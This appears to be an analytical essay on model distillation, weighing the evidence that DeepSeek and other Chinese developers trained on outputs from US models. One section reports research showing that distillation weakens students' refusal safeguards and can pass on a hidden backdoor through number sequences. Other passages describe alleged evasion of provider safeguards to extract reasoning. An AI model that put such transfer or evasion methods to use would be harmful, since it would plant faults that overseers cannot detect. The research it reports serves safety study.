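The word puzzle results support the same conclusion. Distilled models were erratic on the puzzles, but so were models of similar size that had also been through reinforcement learning, including QwQ-32B. The inconsistency therefore isn't unique to distillation. The 7-billion-parameter students solved fewer puzzles overall than the 32-billion-parameter ones, so size affects how often a model succeeds.

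The student's pretraining matters as well as its size. In DeepSeek's results, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did no better than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on AIME and slightly better on GPQA Diamond, although both were trained on the same examples. Size probably matters most for factual knowledge, which was also VibeThinker-3B's weak point.

Kimi K3 is too large for small size to explain its weakness on long tasks. If distillation contributed to the model, the weakness must have other causes, such as gaps in the examples, less reinforcement learning on long tasks or a weaker base model. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which of these causes are responsible.

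### Safeguards may not survive

A student doesn't automatically learn to refuse dangerous requests, and it can lose safeguards it already had. Guha and colleagues gave their models 400 harmful requests and counted how often the answer received the highest rating for harm. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave such answers to 14.5% of the requests. Three generations of OpenThinker models, each better at reasoning than the last, gave them to 36.8%, 42.8% and 55.5%. The training data contained nothing meant to preserve the safeguards. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared a wider range of models and also found that simple distillation for reasoning systematically weakened the students' safeguards.

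The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT, by contrast, produced less toxic text than the original LLaMA models because they copied the refusals and cautious manner in ChatGPT's conversations. The result therefore depends on the training examples. A dataset of mathematics and programming solutions contains few refusals, and fine-tuning on it can weaken the refusal behavior the student learned earlier.

A developer who wants to restore the safeguards can do so with little loss of reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes training reasoning models on their own safe answers. On Qwen3-14B, this cut the average rate of harmful answers from 17.4% to 3.0% and lowered the reasoning score by less than half a point. Using another model's safe answers instead lowered the reasoning score by about 3.5 points. However, a provider cannot make someone who has distilled its model take this step.

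### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also pick up traits that don't appear in their training examples, an effect called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes and extends the original experiment, in which researchers gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal, then fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The student came to prefer the same animal.

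A student can pick up more than harmless preferences this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on data unrelated to the task. Another student acquired a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) from number sequences. Every student remained below its teacher, so this is a poor way to copy ability. The greater worry is that it could pass on a fault that nobody would find by reading the data.

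The main condition for transfer is that teacher and student share a starting model. The original researchers found no transfer between models that had begun training from different random weights. According to their theory, if two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's. If the starting weights differ, the same training has different side effects. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that the shared start is required.

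Tang and colleagues found exceptions to the condition. They trained many pairs of small models from Pythia, a family of open research models, and compared each student with controls whose teacher had no preferred animal. The table shows how many students favoured their teacher's animal more than any control did, and the median increase in that animal's probability among those students. The last row covers Pythia models paired with OLMo models.

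| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer did occur between unrelated models, but it was usually slight. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. Tang and colleagues also found that on-policy distillation passed on preferences more consistently than number sequences did, and with less training.

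The effect doesn't seem to build up when each student teaches the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits down such chains, and the traits mostly faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

Developers who distil their own models into one another are therefore the most exposed, because their teachers and students often come from the same base model. An outsider who trains a Qwen model on a closed rival's answers normally starts from a different base model, so the student should inherit little through unrelated data. But ordinary prose is riskier than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text, which is what an outsider collects from an API.

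## Did DeepSeek distil OpenAI's models?

The accusation that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models combines four claims: that DeepSeek collected the models' outputs, that it trained on those outputs, that the outputs included reasoning OpenAI hides from its customers, and that training on them explains R1's performance. A company could collect outputs and never train on them, or train on them and gain little. The public evidence that DeepSeek collected outputs is fairly good, but the evidence that copying explains R1's performance is poor.

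### January 2025

DeepSeek released V3, the model from which it built R1, in December 2024. Rumours of distillation began soon afterwards, according to *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025). R1 followed on January 20. A week later, technology shares lost almost $1 trillion in a day, because R1 seemed to rival the leading US models at a fraction of the cost.

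On January 28, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. He didn't say what the evidence was. He said only that "it is possible" this amounted to theft of intellectual property.

The next day, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating the matter. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had alerted OpenAI but declined to comment on the story.

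OpenAI's wording was more cautious than Sacks's. In Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, a spokesperson said the company was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". OpenAI declined to give Nolan details of its evidence. Some later accounts were less cautious. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT.

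### Later accusations

In April 2025, a US House committee on competition with China called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unauthorised distillation (Taipei Times, 2025). In meetings with the committee, US AI companies described DeepSeek employees using aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*.

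OpenAI also went further than it had in January. It told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its models' safeguards "to extract reasoning outputs". It said they had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data, and that R1's reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models in structure and phrasing.

OpenAI sent the committee another memo on February 12, 2026. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US companies' work, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. FDD reports that OpenAI also claimed DeepSeek employees reached its models through unauthorised resellers and third-party routers, which pass on other people's requests. The alleged purpose was to train the next generation of R1 (Taipei Times, 2026). The memo makes it more believable that DeepSeek collects OpenAI's outputs, but it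 is weak evidence about how the company trained the original R1 more than a year earlier. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made a similar accusation about Claude against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies.

These accusations aren't all independent. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told the House committee that independent reporting had corroborated its findings about R1. But one of the two articles he cites, Nolan's, reports Sacks's accusation and OpenAI's refusal to explain it without adding any evidence.

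### Models that came out after R1

The US government joined the accusers in September 2026 with NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that also covers five other companies. The agencies say that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. They list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, though most of those models did not exist when R1 came out.

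| Model on the list | Public release | Earliest version of V3 or R1 that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
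| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, if DeepSeek had added the data within about two weeks; otherwise V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names OpenAI used. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025. Either way, at least eight of the 12 models are newer than R1.

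The agencies may have had later versions in mind. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for V3.1 and V3.2, and updated R1 in May 2025. FDD mentions that some developers claim the updated R1 drew on Gemini, which would fit the list. But the agencies' own dates don't fit this reading, because Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. Perhaps the advisory merges several campaigns into one, or the end date is wrong.

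For the original R1, the list leaves only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. It doesn't include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model at the centre of the suspicions in 2025. The agencies also list the skills that DeepSeek allegedly copied, such as legal work, creative writing and agent functions, but not the competition mathematics or programming that R1 became known for. The agencies provide no account records or data samples to support the passage.

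None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as common industry practice, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

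### What the $5.6 million covers

The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" the company acquired through distillation.

Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem* reports that V3's training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At a rental price of $2 per hour, that comes to $5.6 million. News reports, including CyberScoop's, often gave this figure as the cost of R1 instead of V3. It doesn't cover salaries, earlier experiments or the purchase of chips. CyberScoop also reports that High-Flyer, the Chinese trading firm behind DeepSeek, had put at least $420 million into the company.

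DeepSeek published a separate cost for R1 in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The total was $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour:

- $202,000 for R1-Zero, the version trained only with reinforcement learning
- $10,000 for generating fine-tuning data
- $82,000 for training R1 itself

This comes on top of V3's cost, and it leaves out preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

V3's figure is plausible even without a teacher model. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which requires about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, a third of an H800's nominal speed at 16-bit precision and an ordinary rate for a large training run. Distillation wouldn't have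 reduced this computation, because the model had to process the same number of tokens whoever wrote them.

The agencies are right that the figure leaves out any money DeepSeek spent on another company's outputs, but that sum need not have been large. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. Even buying all of them at $60 per million, OpenAI's list price for o1's output, would have cost about $260,000, not counting any discarded answers. If "true cost" means what US companies spent on building their models, it is far higher, but DeepSeek did not have to pay it. The figure would then understate what a developer without a teacher model needs to spend, mainly on research and post-training.

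### Evidence that DeepSeek collected outputs

OpenAI and Microsoft are in the best position to know whether DeepSeek's employees used OpenAI's models, because they have the account records. But they are interested parties and haven't published those records. Microsoft reportedly noticed the activity months before R1 made DeepSeek a famous rival, so the suspicion wasn't just a reaction to DeepSeek's success. OpenAI has since directly accused DeepSeek's employees more than once.

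Some of the activity may have been innocent. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with GPT-4o and o1-mini on about 20 benchmarks, and DeepSeek presumably ran some of those tests itself. It took 64 answers per question from its own models on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, and 16 on MATH-500. Testing an OpenAI model the same way on those three benchmarks alone would require about 22,600 answers. DeepSeek also reports using GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers on two other benchmarks, which could account for some of the grading that OpenAI noticed. But OpenAI also says that DeepSeek employees used its models to filter and transform training data, which benchmarking wouldn't explain.

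DeepSeek's published denials cover only what it trained on, not whether its employees used OpenAI's models. The company therefore probably collected OpenAI's outputs, although nobody has published how much.

### Evidence that it trained on them

At least some text from OpenAI's models entered V3's training data. DeepSeek writes in the revised paper that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek adds that it did not intentionally include text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining.

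DeepSeek gave a similar account when *Nature* reviewed the paper for publication in 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had been trained on whatever AI-written text was already on the web.

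These two denials cover pretraining and reasoning examples, but roughly 200,000 of R1's fine-tuning examples involved writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks outside reasoning. DeepSeek took some of them from the data it had used to fine-tune V3, and neither denial rules out that this data included answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek hasn't released the data, and *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* objects to the *Nature* article's opaque disclosure.

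Without the data, outsiders have looked for traces of OpenAI's models in how DeepSeek's models write. The best-known trace is V3's tendency to identify itself as ChatGPT. In December 2024, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer asked V3 eight times which model it was. Neowin reports that it answered ChatGPT five times and DeepSeek-V3 three times. Mahmood treats this tendency as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled.

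Eight attempts are too few to establish how often the model gives the wrong name, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. More importantly, that rate doesn't measure how much of another model's text it trained on. A model mostly learns its name from a small set of examples during fine-tuning. If there are too few, it may give the name that appeared most often in its training data next to the words "I am a language model", which by 2024 was probably ChatGPT. Neowin notes that Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, similarly claimed to be a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

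DeepSeek could also have deliberately trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, as Gudibande and colleagues did with their ChatGPT imitations. It could have downloaded such a dataset without using OpenAI's API. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of models deliberately trained on collected ChatGPT answers call themselves ChatGPT, and so do 40% of models that picked up its text in other ways. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that DeepSeek had deliberately trained on such answers should then raise that to 67% after seeing V3 call itself ChatGPT.

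OpenAI's claim that R1's reasoning resembles its own models' is more specific, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning. Similar phrasing can arise without copying. During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" was nearly absent from its reasoning at first, then became common after about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later edited the reasoning style, asking for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and the first person. Separating these causes from copying would require control models trained on the same web text without any answers collected from OpenAI's models, and nobody outside DeepSeek can build those.

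V3 learned from some text written by OpenAI's models, and R1 did so indirectly, because it was built on V3. It is plausible that DeepSeek also deliberately collected answers from OpenAI's models and trained on them, most likely when fine-tuning V3, but no public evidence establishes this.

### Evidence about hidden reasoning

OpenAI's o1 was the obvious teacher for a reasoning model. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and the full version in December, but customers couldn't see its raw reasoning trace. The timing of the suspicious activity that Microsoft reportedly noticed in autumn 2024 roughly fits DeepSeek using o1's answers to train R1.

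The only direct claim that DeepSeek got past this restriction is OpenAI's statement to the House committee about "reasoning outputs". The phrase could mean the hidden traces themselves or explanations that the model wrote on request. The 2026 advisory describes explanations of this second kind, in which a user asks a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. These explanations can be good training material, but they may leave out the false starts and corrections in the original trace. Nolan suggests that o1's visible step-by-step answers might have been enough to help train a rival.

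DeepSeek denied all of these possibilities in its statement to the referees, which covers any reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. According to the paper, R1's first few thousand reasoning examples came from R1-Zero, which generated several solutions to each problem. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones, and people and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. DeepSeek also writes in the paper that it took o1's benchmark scores from official reports because the o1 API was hard to access from mainland China. That is slight evidence against large-scale use of o1, though a company with unauthorised access would be unlikely to disclose it.

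The claim about hidden reasoning is therefore OpenAI's word against DeepSeek's. OpenAI could help settle it by publishing the requests and answers it objects to, and DeepSeek could help by publishing its fine-tuning data.

### Whether copying explains R1

DeepSeek's results at each stage of training are the best evidence on this point. The table gives scores on AIME 2024 and on ArenaHard, which tests how well a model answers everyday requests.

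| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| V3 base model | Pretraining only | 15.6 | not given |
| R1-Zero | Base model, then reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| First intermediate version | Base model, then fine-tuning on a few thousand reasoning examples | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| Second intermediate version | Further reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.2 |
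| Third intermediate version | Base model, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Further reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 92.3 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without fine-tuning it on anyone's examples, rewarding it only for correct answers and for using the requested format. R1-Zero still came within two points of R1 on AIME, so DeepSeek had a strong reasoning model of its own that could teach R1. R1-Zero was much weaker than R1 on ArenaHard, so if OpenAI's answers helped R1 directly, they more likely improved its general usefulness than its mathematics.

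The AI-written text in V3's pretraining data doesn't explain the mathematics score either. DeepSeek gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its preview of o1. The OpenAI answers on the web at that time came from models such as GPT-4o, which scored 9.3% on AIME 2024. The same is true of the GPT-4 models in the advisory that were available before R1. A student can do better than its teacher, as R1's own student did at classifying court opinions, but a rise from 9.3% to 77.9% needs another explanation, which reinforcement learning provides.

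These figures come from DeepSeek. Anyone can download R1-Zero and test it, but no one can tell from the weights what DeepSeek trained it on. If the company had secretly added o1's reasoning to the base model's training data, R1-Zero's success would be much less impressive. TinyZero and other independent projects found that the method works on small models, which makes DeepSeek's account more credible, but they didn't reproduce R1 at full size.

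Text from OpenAI's models may also have made the reinforcement learning easier. DeepSeek writes that V3's pretraining data contained a lot of worked reasoning in mathematics and programming, which helped the base model produce solutions worth rewarding. Some of that reasoning probably came from OpenAI's models, but nobody has measured how much it contributed. Even so, R1's strength in mathematics most likely came from a good base model and large-scale reinforcement learning rather than from copying o1.

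## How much has distillation helped Chinese developers?

The 2026 accusations concern newer models than R1, more companies and far more data. Some include figures that make it possible to estimate how much text the companies collected and what it would have cost. It is harder to estimate how much that text improved their models.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation campaigns that broke its terms by collecting outputs from its Claude models on a large scale for training. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each presumably one request and Claude's reply. The same month, Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security.

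Anthropic's largest figures concern Alibaba. In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to people linked to Alibaba's AI lab, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, it put the figure at more than 151 million for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the exchanges came after June 5, at more than three times the earlier daily rate.

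| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What it allegedly wanted from Claude |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, and understanding images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming agents and tool use |
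| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning |

The September figure for Alibaba comes from the same round of disclosures as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its models. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of other press coverage, Anthropic now accuses seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

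The US government has made broader claims with fewer numbers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

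The agencies link some of this data to particular products. They allege that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4's programming and agent abilities. They say Alibaba wanted help with software engineering, customer service dialogue, and creating images and characters. According to CyberInsider, they also claim that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

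As with DeepSeek, the agencies' claims contain mistakes. They list both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" among Moonshot's sources, which are two names for the same model. They also list GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download and use. They say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so any such data must have gone into a later version. These mistakes don't disprove the campaigns, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully and that claims about which model trained which need other evidence.

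### The replies, and distillation in the West

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June accusation either, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext.

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, had not read the US reports when journalists asked about them in September, but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. It added that some US companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models, Xinhua's *China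 firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. The ministry's main argument is that distillation is normal, which is not a denial that the companies trained on Claude's outputs.

Chinese officials had made a similar argument in July, at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. They called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. A US official gave this account to Reuters (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

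The ministry is right that American developers distil Chinese models. SERA, for example, was trained on output from Z.ai's GLM-4.6, and the OpenThoughts models were trained on output from QwQ. But the developers of GLM-4.6 and QwQ had released the weights for others to use, so the comparison with Claude is imperfect.

Some Western developers have also trained on the outputs of closed models. The s1 team used answers from Google's Gemini, and Elon Musk has acknowledged in testimony that his company xAI has used distillation. In Interconnects, Lambert recalls that American academics and builders of open models worried for years that doing this broke providers' terms. The worry faded in 2024, and no provider had taken action against any of the smaller developers. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, as AsiaOne notes.

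The alleged Chinese campaigns stand out for their size and their use of fraudulent accounts. But developers distil whether or not they have large computing budgets, so knowing that a company distils is little help in judging how much it depends on distillation.

### What Chinese documents describe

Evidence from Chinese sources is useful because it doesn't depend on the accusers' claims. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate the process and specialist workers to prepare the data.

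In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

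Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate a team of programming agents. Neither the university nor the two companies responded to Reuters.

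A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry, but they contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

The review therefore confirms that people at leading Chinese companies have trained models on American outputs and written about it openly. But most of the cases are research projects on smaller models or narrow skills. Lambert estimates that a typical fine-tuning dataset for a leading model has about a million prompts, roughly a hundred times the university's 10,750 examples. Projects on that scale can't explain how a group of companies came close to the frontier.

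### From exchanges to tokens and dollars

The number of exchanges is hard to interpret without knowing how long they were. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Epoch AI suggests 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone, or about 7,700 per exchange.

The table applies Lambert's range to each of Anthropic's figures. The costs are based on Anthropic's list price for output from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which is $25 per million tokens. Output from the Claude Sonnet models cost $15 per million.

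| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Cost if all were output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | $40,000–$90,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $0.9–2.1 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | $3.3–8.1 million |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion | $7–18 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | $38–94 million |

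These costs are probably too high. When a model works as an agent, the customer's software usually sends it the task, the relevant files and a record of everything done so far, and sends much of that again at the next step. Most of the tokens are then input, which cost $5 per million on the same models. If nine tenths of the tokens were input, the 150 to 400 billion tokens from Moonshot and MiniMax would have cost about $1 million to $3 million, instead of $4 million to $10 million. The amount of new text would also be much smaller than the total suggests. (The companies may have paid less than list price, or nothing where they used stolen accounts.)

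Even a small part of this would make a large fine-tuning dataset. Lambert compares the total with the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3 and thinks a dataset ten times that size would be reasonable. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 4.3 billion tokens, and MiniMax could have discarded 95% of its tokens and still had more. Lambert concludes that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

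He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and suspects that a small team was experimenting. That is a reasonable guess, but the number of examples isn't a reliable measure of their effect, as LIMO's results with 817 examples showed.

Alibaba's total is too large to be a fine-tuning dataset. By Lambert's range, it would equal 10% to 25% of all the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. More likely, the exchanges were shorter, or Claude was also used for other work. Lambert notes that most distillation is routine data processing, in which a model reads and refines a lot of existing text to produce a little good training material. The US agencies also say that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software development. According to ThePrint, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and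 trained on the replies. Such exchanges count towards a company's total, but customers' questions may not be the most useful ones for training a model.

The low cost estimates also make the companies' persistence weaker evidence that distillation helped them much. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That shows MiniMax wanted the newest outputs, but at an estimated cost of a few million dollars, they would be worth collecting even for a modest improvement in its models.

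### The core of the strategy, or one ingredient

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They say distillation makes the companies' model development much faster and cheaper, but they don't quantify either saving. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

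Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim than the government. It wrote in February that Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such models and supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Those limits would look ineffective if Chinese companies had caught up through their own inventions, but they are still defensible if the companies caught up by copying, which also takes advanced chips at this scale. Lambert has interests on the other side because he builds open models and uses distillation himself.

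Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (summer 2026) that a closed model's outputs mainly help at the start of post-training, in supervised fine-tuning or a similar stage just before it. These outputs give the student model a first version of a behaviour. The developer still has to generate and filter more examples and then do extensive reinforcement learning.

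Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it did when developers relied mainly on fine-tuning. Lambert therefore thinks distillation matters less than it used to. R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning, supports part of this argument. A developer can do reinforcement learning without a teacher model, though this may take more compute and time.

Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts this had much effect, because model graders are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use throughout a large run.

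But he also wrote in February that distillation can bring "massive performance boosts" for skills that a developer hasn't yet built its own training process for. He later gave the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which US companies are far ahead. A newcomer could collect answers from a leading model to get started and then improve through its own training. Claude's skill as an agent was another attractive target in early 2026, because no other model quite matched it. The advantage of distilling from Claude should shrink as more models, including open ones, gain the same skill and developers can distill from them instead.

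Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (separate from Lambert's Interconnects), came to a similar view after visiting most of China's leading AI developers. He describes distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good data. American companies pay specialist firms millions of dollars for examples and judgements from programmers, consultants and other professionals. China has no comparable industry, and one team told Xu that the data suppliers it had tried were poor. He expects that losing access to American models would set Chinese developers back only temporarily, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chip-making machines.

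Xu thought independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax relied on distillation more than Alibaba or Xiaomi, which can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later accusations don't fit this view easily, because by far the largest alleged campaign is Alibaba's. A company can collect a lot of data through distillation without needing it, but then a data shortage is a less convincing explanation for why it distills.

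Lambert's explanation fits Alibaba better. He sees paying for a rival's model as a way to get extra computing power, because a company that can't buy enough chips to generate training data can use the provider's chips instead and pay only for what it uses. Just Security cites a related point from the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers approach the frontier with far less compute.

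### Several times less compute, against a tenfold gap

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute a developer can save by training on a stronger model's outputs. It found that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and asked whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

If a company has a tenth of its rival's compute, and distillation lets it get the same result with a third of the compute, its effective disadvantage falls from 10 times to about 3.3 times. If it needs only a fifth, the disadvantage falls to 2 times. Epoch estimates a "several-fold" saving, which would leave the company behind its rival, but much closer than it would be without distillation.

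Epoch based this on three comparisons:

- **R1's students.** The Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs reached a given score on GPQA Diamond with several times less pretraining compute than ordinary Qwen2.5 models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was a hundredfold or more.
- **Olmo 3.** This model beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch treats six times as an upper limit on what it contributed there.
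- **OpenAI's small models.** Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

None of the three comparisons measures how much distillation saves Chinese developers. The comparison with ordinary Qwen2.5 models includes the benefit of reasoning training in general, some of which those models could have gained through reinforcement learning without a teacher. OpenAI has full access to the teachers of its mini models, and a rival does not. People's preferences can hide large differences in ability, as they did with the imitations of ChatGPT in 2023. Epoch calls its conclusion a weak guess and notes that the comparisons use different units (training data in one, parameters in another), neither of which translates neatly into compute.

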